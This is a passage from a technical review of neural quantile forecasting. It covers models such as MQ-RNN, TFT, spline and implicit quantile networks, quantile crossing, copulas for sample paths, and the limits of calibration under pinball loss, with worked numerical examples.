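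MQ-RNN forecast only five quantile levels, 0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99, and linear interpolation supplied the other 94. Linear interpolation is crude in the tails. In the demand example from the previous section, a straight line from the P75 to the P99 gives a P90 of 534.1, while the true value is 525.6. A finer grid might therefore have improved MQ-RNN's scores.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

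*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) uses the same direct strategy and pinball loss with a different network. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) has layers that weight the input variables by relevance, recurrent layers for patterns between nearby steps, and an attention layer that picks out relevant steps from further back.

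All of this produces a vector for each future step, and each quantile is a linear function of that vector:

ŷ = W × vector + b

Each quantile level has its own weights W and constant b, which apply to every forecast step. The TFT for electricity used vectors of 160 numbers, so each quantile level added 161 parameters to the network. The P90 forecast is not constrained to be larger than the P50 forecast, so the quantiles can cross.

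Lim and colleagues trained at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Their loss sums over the levels but averages over training samples and steps, which would give 38/3 = 12.7 for the three-step example. Many other models also average over the levels, which would give 38/9 = 4.2. The same forecasts minimize both of these versions and the plain sum of 38. However, the gradients differ in size, so plain gradient descent needs a different learning rate for each version. Training losses from different papers also can't be compared directly.

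The evaluation used q-risk at quantile levels 0.5 and 0.9 on four datasets: electricity use by 370 customers, traffic on San Francisco freeways, log grocery sales, and stock index volatility.

| Dataset | Horizon | TFT, P90 | MQ-RNN, P90 | DeepAR, P90 | MQ-RNN's P50 risk relative to TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 24 hours | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 40% higher |
| Traffic | 24 hours | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.099 | 23% higher |
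| Grocery sales | 30 days | 0.147 | 0.152 | 0.230 | 7% higher |
| Volatility | 5 days | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 7% higher |

The TFT had the lowest risk on every dataset at both quantile levels, but the comparison covers only models available in 2019. Lim and colleagues took several competing models' electricity and traffic scores, including DeepAR's, from an earlier paper. They also trained the TFT to forecast P10 but did not score those forecasts.

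The TFT ablations removed parts of the network one at a time but did not replace the pinball loss, so the results are better evidence about the network than about the loss. Lim and colleagues do credit quantile regression with some of the gain on traffic data, where more than 90% of the values lie between 0 and 0.1 and the rest are spread up to 1, a shape that a normal distribution fits badly. But on electricity data, MQ-RNN's P50 risk was 0.077, slightly worse than the 0.075 of DeepAR, which is trained by likelihood and feeds its samples back in as inputs.

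### Near steps and distant steps

In their basic form, MQ-RNN and the TFT weight all steps equally. But distant steps are harder to forecast, so they contribute more to the loss. In the series that starts at 100, the standard deviation of the outcome is 10 at step 1 and 53 at step 28. The smallest possible expected loss of a P90 forecast is 0.175 times the standard deviation, so it rises from 1.8 to 9.3. The last 14 days of the 28-day horizon contribute 64% of the expected loss even when every forecast equals the true quantile.

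This matters when someone uses the total to choose between models or to decide when to stop training. Here, lowering the loss in the last week by 10% reduces the total more than lowering it in the first week by 20%. Anyone who cares about the first week should look at its loss separately.

The gradient of each loss term with respect to the forecast depends only on whether the outcome is above or below the forecast. A forecast that is a tenth of a standard deviation too low therefore receives the same average gradient at step 28 as at step 1. With squared error, the typical gradient would be about five times as large at step 28 as at step 1.

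Even with gradients of equal size at the output, tomorrow's forecast has little influence on the network, because the shared layers receive gradients from all 28 steps and tomorrow is only one of them. How much each step changes a given weight also depends on how sensitive that step's forecast is to the weight.

Some later models therefore give near steps more weight. *Kairos* (2025), a pretrained forecaster, multiplies the pinball loss at step h by

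w = (ln H − ln h) / H

and Feng, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROSAGENT*, use the same logarithmic decay in a system that adds a language model to Kairos. With a horizon of 96 steps, the first step gets 4.6 times the weight it would have in a plain average. The weight falls below that of a plain average after step 35, and the first 24 steps carry 59% of the total.

At the last step h equals H, so the formula gives a weight of zero. In the three-step example the weights would be 0.37, 0.14 and 0, and the bad miss on the third day would not count in the loss. Kairos avoids the zero by replacing h with a number slightly below H at the last step. For 96 steps, the resulting weight is still over 400,000 times smaller than the weight on the first step, so the forecast for the last step depends almost entirely on what the network learns from the other steps.

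Like the weights on different series, positive step weights change how the network trades off its errors but not which forecast is best at each step. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares uniform weights with linear, hyperbolic and exponential decay, using an objective that rewards accuracy and stability and does not include the pinball loss. Uniform weights put more emphasis on long horizons. With linear decay, the model was more accurate at medium and long horizons than one fitted by maximum likelihood, but modestly less accurate one step ahead.

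### Why P90s do not add

A shop that orders once for two days needs a quantile of the two-day total. Suppose demand on each day is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Each day's P90 is 112.8, and the two add up to 225.6. If the days are independent, their total has mean 200 and standard deviation √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so its P90 is 218.1. Stocking 225.6 would cover demand about 96.5% of the time, instead of 90%.

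The right answer depends on how the two days move together:

| Correlation between the days | P90 of the two-day total |
|---|---|
| −1 | 200.0 |
| −0.5 | 212.8 |
| 0 | 218.1 |
| 0.5 | 222.2 |
| 1 | 225.6 |

Adding the P90s is correct only in the last row, where a high first day always comes with an equally high second day.

For any given daily forecasts, the expected summed pinball loss is the same in every row. Each term contains one forecast and the outcome of one step, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The expected loss therefore depends on each day's distribution and not on the correlation between days, and daily P90s of 112.8 are the best forecasts in every row. A network may use the correlation between past days to make better forecasts, but its output doesn't describe the correlation between future days.

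More training data would not help, because *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that continuous distributions for the separate steps never determine the probabilities of events that depend on the whole path. In the two-day example, the chance that demand exceeds its P90 on at least one day is 10% if the days move together perfectly, 19% if they are independent and 20% if they move in opposite directions. The same problem affects an engineer who wants to know when a machine's vibration will first pass a safety limit, or a bank that wants the P99 of its loss over five days.

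The error grows with the number of steps. Seven daily P90s add up to 789.7, while the P90 of the total over seven independent days is 733.9. A shop that stocked the sum of the P90s would cover the week's demand 99.97% of the time and hold about 56 units more than it needs for 90%. Medians can fail in the other direction. The slow-selling product that averages 0.3 units a day has a daily median of 0, so its seven medians add up to 0, but its weekly total has a median of 2 if the days are independent. Only means always add up, and a model trained on the pinball loss doesn't forecast the mean, though it can be approximated from the quantiles.

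### Training on totals, or on whole paths

If a shop always orders for the same period, the simplest remedy is to forecast that period's total as another output, with its own pinball loss. *Deep Generative Quantile-Copula Models for Probabilistic Forecasting* (Wen and Torkkola, 2019) describes how Amazon extended this idea. A 52-week horizon contains too many possible order periods to train on all of them, so the network forecasts totals for about 235 and interpolates the rest.

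The network learns each total separately, so its forecasts can contradict one another. Wen and Torkkola found that in 7% to 9% of cases the quantile forecast for a longer period was lower than the one for a shorter period inside it. Demand can't be negative, so the true quantile for the longer period can't be lower. The separate totals also don't give the correlation between weeks.

Their own model adds a copula, which is a joint distribution of quantile levels. Each level on its own is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but the levels for different weeks are related. To draw one path in the two-day example with a correlation of 0.5, the model would:

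1. draw two independent standard normal numbers, say 1.0 and 0.2
2. replace the second with 0.5 × 1.0 + √0.75 × 0.2 = 0.67, which makes the two correlated
3. convert them to quantile levels with the normal distribution function, giving 0.84 and 0.75
4. read off the forecasts at those levels, 110.0 and 106.7

The total for this path is 216.7. Many such paths give the distribution of the total. The normal distribution describes only the relation between the levels, and the distribution of demand itself can have any shape.

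Wen and Torkkola train the quantile part first, with the pinball loss at randomly drawn levels. A small additional network learns the reverse mapping, from an outcome to its level. On the training data, it might place one week's demand at level 0.8 and the next week's at 0.75. Training then picks the correlations that make the observed levels most likely, and the correlations can differ by product and date.

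They tested the model on weekly demand for 180,000 Amazon products, forecasting from each week of 2017. The table gives the pinball loss for demand totals that start right after the forecast origin, relative to the loss of a network that forecasts selected totals and fits a gamma distribution to its P50 and P90 forecasts.

| Model | P10 | P50 | P90 | P95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles with a copula | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
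| The same quantiles, weeks independent | 1.65 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Samples fed back step by step | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.87 | 2.30 |

Removing the copula left the median forecast of the total as accurate as before but raised the loss at level 0.95 by almost 80%. When weeks are sampled independently, high weeks tend to cancel low ones, so the distribution of totals is too narrow. For single weeks, the versions with and without the copula were close at most levels. The model that fed its samples back did badly even on single weeks, with a P90 loss 66% above the baseline, mostly because its forecasts for distant weeks were too low. At the tails, training directly on totals was at least as accurate as using the copula, but the copula's forecasts all come from the same paths and are therefore always consistent with one another.

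A copula can also be added to a finished model. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues do this in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), using a single number ρ for each series, the correlation between successive values in its history. They set the correlation between two steps k apart to ρ to the power k. For a daily series with ρ = 0.9, adjacent days have a correlation of 0.9 and days a week apart have a correlation of 0.48. The resulting paths were about as realistic as those from rolling pretrained models forward, or better, and took far less time to generate.

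The correlation in a series' history is only a proxy for the correlation that matters, which is between the forecast errors at different steps. A series with a steady trend has a ρ close to 1 even if its deviations from the trend are independent. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, but found that using past correlations still helps. On 14 forecasting tasks, they turned the quantiles from three pretrained models into 100 values per step and changed only how they joined those values into paths, so every method had the same pinball loss. Joining the values according to past correlations improved the variogram score by 22% over joining them at random. This score compares the gaps between pairs of steps in the paths with the gaps in the actual outcomes. The energy score, which extends the CRPS to whole paths, improved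 by less than 3%.

### No terms between series

The summed loss scores each series separately, just as it does each step, so it doesn't measure whether the forecasts rank the series correctly. Suppose one share returns 1% and another 2%. Forecasts of 0.4% and 2.6% rank the shares correctly, while forecasts of 1.6% and 1.4% rank them the wrong way round. Every forecast misses by 0.6 percentage points, so the summed pinball loss at level 0.5 is 0.6 for both pairs, although an investor who buys the higher-ranked share would much prefer the first.

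*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines 18 published training objectives of pretrained time series models. Six use quantile losses, and the others include squared error, likelihoods and cross-entropy. None has a term that depends on two series together.

Wan and colleagues ran experiments on hourly returns of 1,000 US shares, for which pretrained models gave nearly flat forecasts that ranked the shares poorly. The flatness is partly appropriate, since returns are barely predictable and a good point forecast should then stay close to the average. Rescaling the forecasts can't fix the poor ranking. Adding a term to squared error for the correlation between forecasts and outcomes across shares nearly tripled that correlation, while training on the correlation alone produced forecasts more than 20 times too large. These results don't show how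 much a similar term would improve a model trained on the pinball loss.

Some pretrained models read several related series at once, which can improve the forecast for each series but doesn't make the output a joint forecast. Choi and colleagues ran their three models in this mode, then joined the values according to past correlations between series. This still improved the variogram score between series by 4.7% on average, with gains in 11 of the 14 tasks. The improvement between steps was far larger.

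## 2018 to 2022: quantiles that cross, and forecasts at every level

A network with a separate output for each quantile level can predict a P90 below its P50. Forecasters call this quantile crossing. *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026), a paper on forecasting share prices, gives the example of a P10 of 95, a P50 of 105 and a P90 of 100. These imply a 90% chance that the price will be at most 100 but only a 50% chance that it will be at most 105, which is impossible.

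### Why fitted quantiles cross

True quantiles never decrease as the level rises, but the summed pinball loss has a separate term for each level and doesn't require the predicted quantiles to stay in order, so they can cross. In *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007), Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon attribute crossing to misspecification and estimation error.

Misspecification means that the model is too simple for the data. Suppose a shop fits straight lines to its sales at temperature x, in degrees Celsius, and gets 100 + 2x for the P50 and 110 + 3x for the P90. At 20 degrees the forecasts are 140 and 170. Two lines with different slopes always cross, here at −10 degrees, and on colder days the P90 is below the P50. At −12 degrees the P50 is 76 and the P90 is 74. More data would not help if the true quantiles follow curves that a straight line can't match.

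The last layer of many neural forecasters has the same weakness. In the Temporal Fusion Transformer, each quantile is a linear function of one shared vector, so the gap between the P90 and the P50 is too. Training tends to make the gap positive for vectors that occur often, but some vectors make it negative unless the two levels have identical weights.

Estimation error can make quantiles cross even if the model has the right form, especially when the levels are close together. For normally distributed demand with mean 500 and standard deviation 20, the P50 and P90 are 25.6 units apart, but the P50 and P51 are 0.5 apart, so an error of one unit in either can put them in the wrong order. Fine grids should therefore cross more often than coarse ones, though often by tiny amounts. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) reports crossing in more than 80% of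 observations in some complicated datasets when each level is fitted separately, counting any observation where at least one pair of neighbouring levels is in the wrong order.

Adjusting each level of a finished forecast separately can also make the quantiles cross. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) tests a method that raises a predicted quantile after an outcome above it and lowers it after an outcome below it. Applied separately to each level of 750 series of COVID-19 death forecasts, the method produced at least one pair of crossed quantiles at 87% of time steps on average.

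### Sorting the outputs

The simplest fix is to sort the predicted values in ascending order, so that 95, 105 and 100 become 95, 100 and 105. Chernozhukov and colleagues proved that the sorted quantile curve is never further from the true one than the original. For example, if the true P50 and P90 are 11 and 13 and a model predicts 12 and 10, sorting reduces the errors from 1 and 3 to 1 and 1.

Sorting also never raises the summed pinball loss, whatever the outcome. To see why, write the loss as

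L = q (y − ŷ) + max(ŷ − y, 0)

which equals the usual two-line formula. Suppose the forecast at a lower level q₁ is a, the forecast at a higher level q₂ is b, and a is greater than b. Swapping the two forecasts doesn't change the sum of the "max" terms, because a and b still appear once each. Only the terms with q change, and the summed loss falls by

(q₂ − q₁)(a − b)

Swapping two crossed quantile forecasts lowers their summed quantile loss by the same amount for every outcome y, because y cancels. For a predicted P50 of 12 and P90 of 10, the loss falls by (0.9 − 0.5) × (12 − 10) = 0.8.

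| Outcome | Loss with P50 = 12, P90 = 10 | Loss with P50 = 10, P90 = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |
| 15 | 1.5 + 4.5 = 6.0 | 2.5 + 2.7 = 5.2 |

With more than two levels, repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order sorts the forecasts, and each swap lowers the loss. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) proves the general result this way. It also proves the same guarantee for isotonic projection, which replaces the forecasts with the ordered list closest to them in squared distance. Projection turns 12 and 10 into 11 and 11. The summed loss is then 0 for an outcome of 11 and 5.6 for an outcome of 15, so projection does better than sorting in the first case and worse in the second. In a simulation modelled on their earnings data, Chernozhukov and colleagues found sorting clearly more accurate than projection.

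Sorting quantile estimates never increases their summed loss, on training data or new data. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* is therefore misleading when it objects that sorted estimates no longer minimise the original loss.

But the guarantee covers only the sum of the losses. When the outcome is 15, the P50's loss rises from 1.5 to 2.5, which matters to someone who uses only the median. The guarantee also requires every level to have the same weight. If the median has twice the weight, the total for the same outcome rises from 7.5 to 7.7.

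Sorting also leaves the predicted numbers unchanged. If the true P50 and P90 are 20 and 25, sorting 12 and 10 still leaves both forecasts far too low. Sorting doesn't fix a model that is too simple either. In the temperature example, both lines give 80 at −10 degrees, so there is nothing to sort, yet the forecast has no gap between the median and the P90. At −12 degrees, sorting gives 74 and 76, a gap of only 2. Chernozhukov and colleagues call a crossing that persists with unlimited data "a rather obvious sign of specification error" and recommend a more flexible model, so it is worth counting the crossings before sorting them.

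### Outputs that cannot cross

A network can also be designed so that its quantiles never cross. It outputs one unrestricted number for the lowest quantile and one for each gap between neighbouring quantiles. A function such as the softplus, ln(1 + eʳ), turns the raw output r for each gap into a positive number, and adding the gaps to the lowest quantile one by one gives the rest.

For example, suppose the outputs for P10, P50 and P90 are −1.28, 0.954 and 0.954 on a normalised scale. The softplus of 0.954 is 1.28, so P50 and P90 are each 1.28 above the quantile before them, and the three quantiles are −1.28, 0 and 1.28. In the demand example, they convert to 474.4, 500 and 525.6.

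Building each quantile by adding a softplus gap to the one below leaves the pinball loss the same but changes its gradients. If the outcome is above the P10, P50 and P90, the gradient for the lowest output is −0.1 − 0.5 − 0.9 = −1.5, because raising that output raises all three quantiles. On a grid of 99 levels, the P99 is the sum of the P1 and 98 gaps, so an error in a low quantile carries through to all the higher ones. Starting from the median and working outwards reduces the longest sum to 49 gaps. Softplus is always positive, so the model can only approximate a product whose P10 and P50 are both 0.

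Another way to prevent crossing is to constrain ordinary quantile outputs to stay in order during training. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* notes that such constraints may improve accuracy by limiting overfitting. But they add computation, and they guarantee the order only at the inputs where the forecaster imposes them. Sorting takes almost no computation and orders the quantiles at every input.

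Park, Maddix and colleagues at Amazon built the incremental idea into a single network layer in *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile Crossing for Distribution-free Time Series Forecasting* (2021). Their model also interpolates between the trained levels and extrapolates beyond them, so a user can ask for a P95 even if the model was trained only on P10, P50 and P90.

### A curve for all levels

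Spline models output the whole quantile function, the curve that gives the forecast for every level from 0 to 1. Jan Gasthaus and colleagues introduced this approach to neural forecasting in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Spline Quantile Function RNNs* (2019). Their recurrent network outputs the curve's starting value, its slopes, and the levels at which the slope changes. Because the slopes can't be negative, the quantiles can't cross.

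The training loss is the CRPS, which equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels. For a curve made of straight pieces, this integral has an exact formula. Take a forecast with a single piece,

Q(q) = 460 + 80q

which spreads demand evenly between 460 and 540. If the outcome is 500, the curve reaches it at level a = (500 − 460) / 80 = 0.5. Forecasts below level a are too low and forecasts above it are too high, so

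CRPS = 2 ∫ q (y − Q(q)) dq from 0 to a + 2 ∫ (1 − q)(Q(q) − y) dq from a to 1

Both integrands are quadratic in q, and with s for the slope of the curve, here 80, the result is

CRPS = s (a³ + (1 − a)³) / 3 = 80 × 0.25 / 3 = 6.67

With several pieces, the formula has a similar term for each, and the network can learn from the formula's gradient without a preselected grid of levels.

The forecaster has to choose the number of pieces. A curve made of straight pieces also has a lowest and a highest value, and it gives no probability to outcomes outside that range. Maximum likelihood would give such an outcome an infinite loss, whereas the CRPS grows only linearly with the outcome's distance from the range. But to forecast rare extremes, such as floods, a model needs a tail. EQRN, a recurrent model that Besher and colleagues describe, adds a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for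 extreme values, to its quantile forecasts.

Spline models are still used. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) predicts a separate spline for each of several future periods, and approximates the CRPS with a sum over a grid of levels instead of using the exact formula.

### The level as an input

An implicit quantile network takes the quantile level as an input, along with the history, and returns the forecast for that level. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues developed the idea at DeepMind in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for agents that learn to play Atari games. Their network predicts the distribution of total future reward from each possible move.

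The network first turns the level q into 64 cosines, cos(πiq) for i from 0 to 63, which give it a much more varied signal than q alone. For q = 0.5 the cosines start 1, 0, −1, and for q = 0.9 they start 1, −0.95, 0.81. A small layer converts the cosines into a vector of the same length as the network's summary of the game, and the network multiplies the two vectors element by element.

Dabney and colleagues train their agent by drawing quantile levels at random between 0 and 1 and applying the pinball loss with a smoothed kink. On 57 games, their agent's median score was 218% of a human player's, compared with 193% for an earlier agent that learned a fixed set of quantiles. Drawing more levels per update made early learning much faster, but eight were enough for most of the long-run gain.

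A model that can output the quantile at any level can also estimate conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in a tail, by averaging its outputs at random levels within that tail. Dabney and colleagues did this with the lower tail to make agents that avoid risky moves.

### Random levels and the integral

Each training step sees only a few random levels, yet the network learns the whole curve. Smyl, Oreshkin and colleagues (2024), in *Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand*, explain this by linking the random loss to the CRPS. If the level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected pinball loss for one outcome is

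E[L] = ∫ L dq, with q from 0 to 1

which is half the CRPS. Averaged over many training examples, the random losses therefore approach half the average CRPS.

For the curve Q(q) = 460 + 80q and an outcome of 500, half the CRPS is 3.33. If the random levels are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the forecasts are 476, 500 and 532, and the losses are 4.8, 0 and 3.2, which average 2.67. Another three levels would give a different average, but over many draws the mean approaches 3.33. The nine deciles always give 3.56, which is 7% too high, and more examples don't reduce this error. Random levels remove the bias of a fixed grid but add noise to each training step.

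The forecaster can also draw the levels unevenly during training. With even draws, only one level in a hundred is above 0.99 on average, so the network gets little direct training on extreme quantiles. Smyl and colleagues mention the Beta distribution, which can concentrate the levels at the extremes or in the middle. The expected loss is then an integral over the levels, weighted by the probability density of drawing each one, like the weighted scores of Gneiting and Ranjan.

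### From Atari to forecasting

In *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021), Gouttes, Rasul and colleagues attached an implicit quantile network to a recurrent network and trained it on the pinball loss, with a new random quantile level for every observation. To forecast, the model draws a random level, predicts the quantile at that level and uses it as the input for the next step. A quantile at a random level is a random draw from the predicted distribution, so repeating this gives sample paths.

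They compared the model with the spline model and DeepAR, using the same recurrent network and untuned settings for all three. The table gives the CRPS.

| Dataset | Spline, 50 pieces | DeepAR, Student-t | Implicit quantile network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.078 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| Traffic | 0.153 | 0.172 | 0.139 |
| Wikipedia | 0.283 | 0.235 | 0.207 |

The implicit network was best on all three datasets, though only narrowly on electricity. Its advantage there did not extend to the tails, since DeepAR had a much better score for its 95% interval (6.79 against 8.74). All the models trained for only ten passes, and tuning might have changed the order.

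The main cost is sampling, as with DeepAR: every forecast needs many paths, and Gouttes and colleagues use 100.

The network is not constrained to give higher values at higher quantile levels, so its quantiles can cross. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) makes the same point about networks that take the level as an input. But Gouttes and colleagues calculate their quantiles from the sampled values, and quantiles of a sample are always in order. For a single forecast step, this repairs crossing in the same way as sorting. Chernozhukov and colleagues define the sorted curve as the quantiles of values drawn from the fitted model at random levels.

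The any-quantile forecaster of Smyl and colleagues avoids sampling. Its network takes the history and one level and returns that quantile for every step of the horizon at once. They built any-quantile versions of ESRNN, which combines exponential smoothing with a recurrent network, and N-BEATS, a deep network of fully connected layers. On hourly electricity demand for 35 European countries, they report better accuracy than statistical and neural competitors. Each additional level requires extra computation, whereas a network with fixed outputs produces all its levels together.

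### Three choices in 2026

Forecasters still handle crossing in different ways. *Toto 2.0* trains nine outputs, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, without constraining their order, and sorts them when it forecasts. Training with the pinball loss already puts the outputs roughly in order, and sorting corrects the exceptions with almost no extra computation.

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, also train a small model for economic data on nine unconstrained levels, but report its outputs unsorted. They evaluate only the median, so crossing doesn't affect their results. Sorting could have changed those results, because it would replace the predicted median with the fifth smallest of the nine values. Anyone who builds intervals from the model's other quantiles would still have to deal with crossing.

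In *Aurora-X*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) chose an implicit quantile network as the last part of a forecaster with about a billion parameters, because fixed levels restrict users who need unusual intervals or tail quantiles, and because sampling whole paths is slow. Aurora-X forecasts in patches of 48 steps. In training, it draws several random levels for each patch and averages the pinball loss over those levels and over the steps with known outcomes, which approximates the integral over levels, as in the any-quantile forecaster. But Aurora-X normalises the outcomes and transforms them with the inverse hyperbolic sine, so the loss approximates the CRPS on that scale, where large errors count for less than in the original units.

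The main network runs once per forecast, and the last part then produces any requested quantile levels in parallel. Wu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on five benchmarks. Aurora-X also differs from its competitors in architecture and staged training, so these results are weak evidence that the implicit network itself helps.

Aurora-X has no constraint against crossing and, unlike the model of Gouttes and colleagues, it doesn't calculate its quantiles from samples. If its predictions are sorted only across the levels a user requests, the value for one level can depend on which others were requested. For example, if the model predicts 12 for the P50 and 10 for the P90, a user who asks only for the P90 gets 10, but a user who asks for both gets a P90 of 12 after sorting. This can be avoided by evaluating the model on a fine, fixed grid of levels, sorting the results, and reading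 every requested quantile from the sorted list. The grid adds little computation in Aurora-X because the main network still runs only once.

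## 2019 to 2023: how far the loss guarantees calibration

Predicted quantiles can be in the right order and still be wrong. A shop's forecast may give a P10 of 95 and a P90 of 105 every day, while demand falls outside that range half the time. Minimising the pinball loss rules this out only if data are unlimited, the model can represent any function of its inputs, training finds the global minimum, and the future resembles the past. The model then predicts the true quantile for every input, so 90% of outcomes fall at or below its P90 on every kind of day.

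Real forecasters don't fully meet any of these conditions. Their models are too simple or overfit limited data, and demand can change from one year to the next.

### Coverage on average and coverage on each kind of day

Marginal coverage is coverage averaged over all inputs, and conditional coverage is coverage for one particular input. Suppose half of a shop's days are quiet, with normally distributed demand of mean 460 and standard deviation 20. The other half are busy, with mean 540 and the same standard deviation. A forecaster who issues the same P90 every day should choose 556.8. Demand stays below it on almost every quiet day and on 80% of busy days, so marginal coverage is 90%.

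The two errors cancel in the average coverage, but the shop still orders about 70 units too many on quiet days and runs out on one busy day in five. The true P90s are 485.6 for quiet days and 565.6 for busy days. Forecasts at these values have 90% coverage on both kinds of day, and therefore also overall.

Chung, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, call the stricter property individual calibration and note that it usually can't be verified from a finite dataset without further assumptions. The same combination of inputs may occur only once, and one outcome is almost no evidence of whether a 90% probability is correct. Group calibration is a compromise that requires the right coverage within groups of examples. Chung and colleagues test it by drawing 20 random groups of a given size from the test data and recording the worst calibration error among them.

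The pinball loss penalises errors that cancel out, but training can reduce them only if the model's inputs include information about the kind of day. Without that information, the model's best P90 forecast is 556.8.

### From a small excess loss to a good quantile

Training never quite reaches the minimum, so it matters how far a nearly optimal forecast can be from the true quantile. The excess loss is the forecast's expected loss minus the smallest possible expected loss. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, proved that a small excess loss implies a small distance to the true quantile if outcomes lie within fixed limits and there is enough probability close to the true quantile on both sides.

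The argument is easiest to see for one input. Suppose the density of the outcome is at least b near the true quantile. At a distance s above that quantile, F exceeds q by at least bs, and this difference is the slope of the expected loss. Adding up the slope from 0 to a distance d gives

excess loss ≥ b d² / 2

and the same holds below the quantile. So d is at most √(2 × excess loss / b), and halving the distance takes a quarter of the excess loss.

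The theorem extends this to all inputs at once. If outcomes lie between −1 and 1, and the density is at least b within a distance a of the true quantile for every input, then

mean squared distance ≤ 4 × excess loss / (a b)

This holds for any forecasting function with values in the same range, including a neural network. Steinwart and Christmann also cover distributions whose density falls to zero at the quantile, where the distance shrinks more slowly than the square root of the excess loss. If the quantile has positive probability, the distance shrinks faster, in proportion to the excess loss. The slow-selling product from the first section is an example, since it sells nothing on 74% of days and so has a median of 0. A median forecast slightly above 0 adds 0.24 to the loss per unit of distance, so a forecast with an excess loss of 0.01 is only about 0.04.

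The square root makes the guarantee rather weak in practice. For normal demand with mean 500 and standard deviation 20, a P90 forecast whose excess loss is about 1% of the minimum loss can be 2.8 units too high or too low, so its coverage can be anywhere from 87% to 92%. At level 0.99, the same 1% allows outcomes to exceed the forecast up to 1.4% of the time instead of 1%.

The bound also applies only to the average over inputs, so forecasts for rare inputs can be much worse. People using the model can't calculate its excess loss because they don't know the smallest possible loss. For example, an average loss of 3.6 on new data is excellent if the minimum is 3.5 but poor if it is 2.

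### How a lower loss can come with worse calibration

The expected loss combines two qualities of a forecast. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) writes it as

expected loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant forecast. The other two terms come from replacing each value the forecaster issued with the actual q-quantile of the outcomes on the occasions when it was issued. Miscalibration is how much this replacement lowers the loss. Discrimination is how much lower the loss of the replaced forecasts is than that of the best constant forecast. *The quantile score and its decomposition* (Bentzien and Friederichs, 2014) uses the meteorologists' names, which are reliability for miscalibration, resolution for discrimination, and uncertainty.

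Here is the split at level 0.9 for three forecasters in the shop with quiet and busy days. The second accounts for the kind of day, but its P90 is always 10 units too low.

| Forecaster | Coverage | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same P90 every day | 90% | 0 | 0 | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| Adjusted to the day, 10 too low | 78% | 0.54 | 3.29 | 6.80 | 4.05 |
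| True P90s | 90% | 0 | 3.29 | 6.80 | 3.51 |

The second forecaster's loss is 40% lower than the first's, although its coverage is 12 percentage points too low. If the shop's costs match the loss, the shop would save money by switching to the second forecaster, so the low coverage is not a defect. It is a problem for someone who needs 90% coverage, such as a supplier whose contract promises to meet demand on nine days out of ten.

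*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) concludes from the same decomposition that minimising the expected loss means improving calibration and discrimination at once. The two don't conflict at the minimum, as the last row of the table illustrates. Before reaching it, a model can lower its loss even as its calibration worsens, provided its discrimination improves by more. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves a general version for scores of whole distributions that also separates out the loss due to missing information. For the shop's constant forecaster, it would split the loss of 6.80 into 3.29 from not knowing the kind of day and 3.51 that remains even when the kind of day is known. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) splits the quantile loss at every level and integrates the parts, which gives the same three terms for the CRPS.

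Another way to see the trade-off is through intervals. For a central interval that should miss a share β of outcomes, the pinball losses of its two ends add up to

(β / 2) × width + distance of the outcome outside the interval

For an 80% interval, the losses at the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles add up to 0.1 times the interval's width plus the distance from the interval to the outcome, which is zero if the outcome is inside. If the interval runs from 80 to 120 and the outcome is 126, the sum is 0.1 × 40 + 6 = 10. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* labels the two terms "sharpness" and "calibration". The second label is loose, because the term measures how far outcomes fall outside the interval, not how often. Narrowing the interval by 10 units lowers the first term by 1 on every forecast and raises the second only when the outcome lands outside the narrower interval.

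### Too many parameters for the data

Even a model of exactly the right form misses too often when it has many parameters for its data. The counts of outcomes below the fit balance on the training sample, as the second section showed, but not on new data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, calculated the shortfall for linear quantile regression. In their setting the true quantile is a linear function of d normally distributed inputs, the noise has any smooth distribution, and there are n training examples. For levels above 0.5 and a small ratio d/n, the coverage on new data is approximately

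q − (q − 1/2) × d/n

With q = 0.9 and ten examples per input, this gives a coverage of 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86, so 14% of new outcomes exceed the P90 instead of 10%. Low quantiles err in the opposite direction. About 14% of outcomes fall below the P10, and the interval between the two covers about 72% of outcomes instead of 80%. The median does not have this error.

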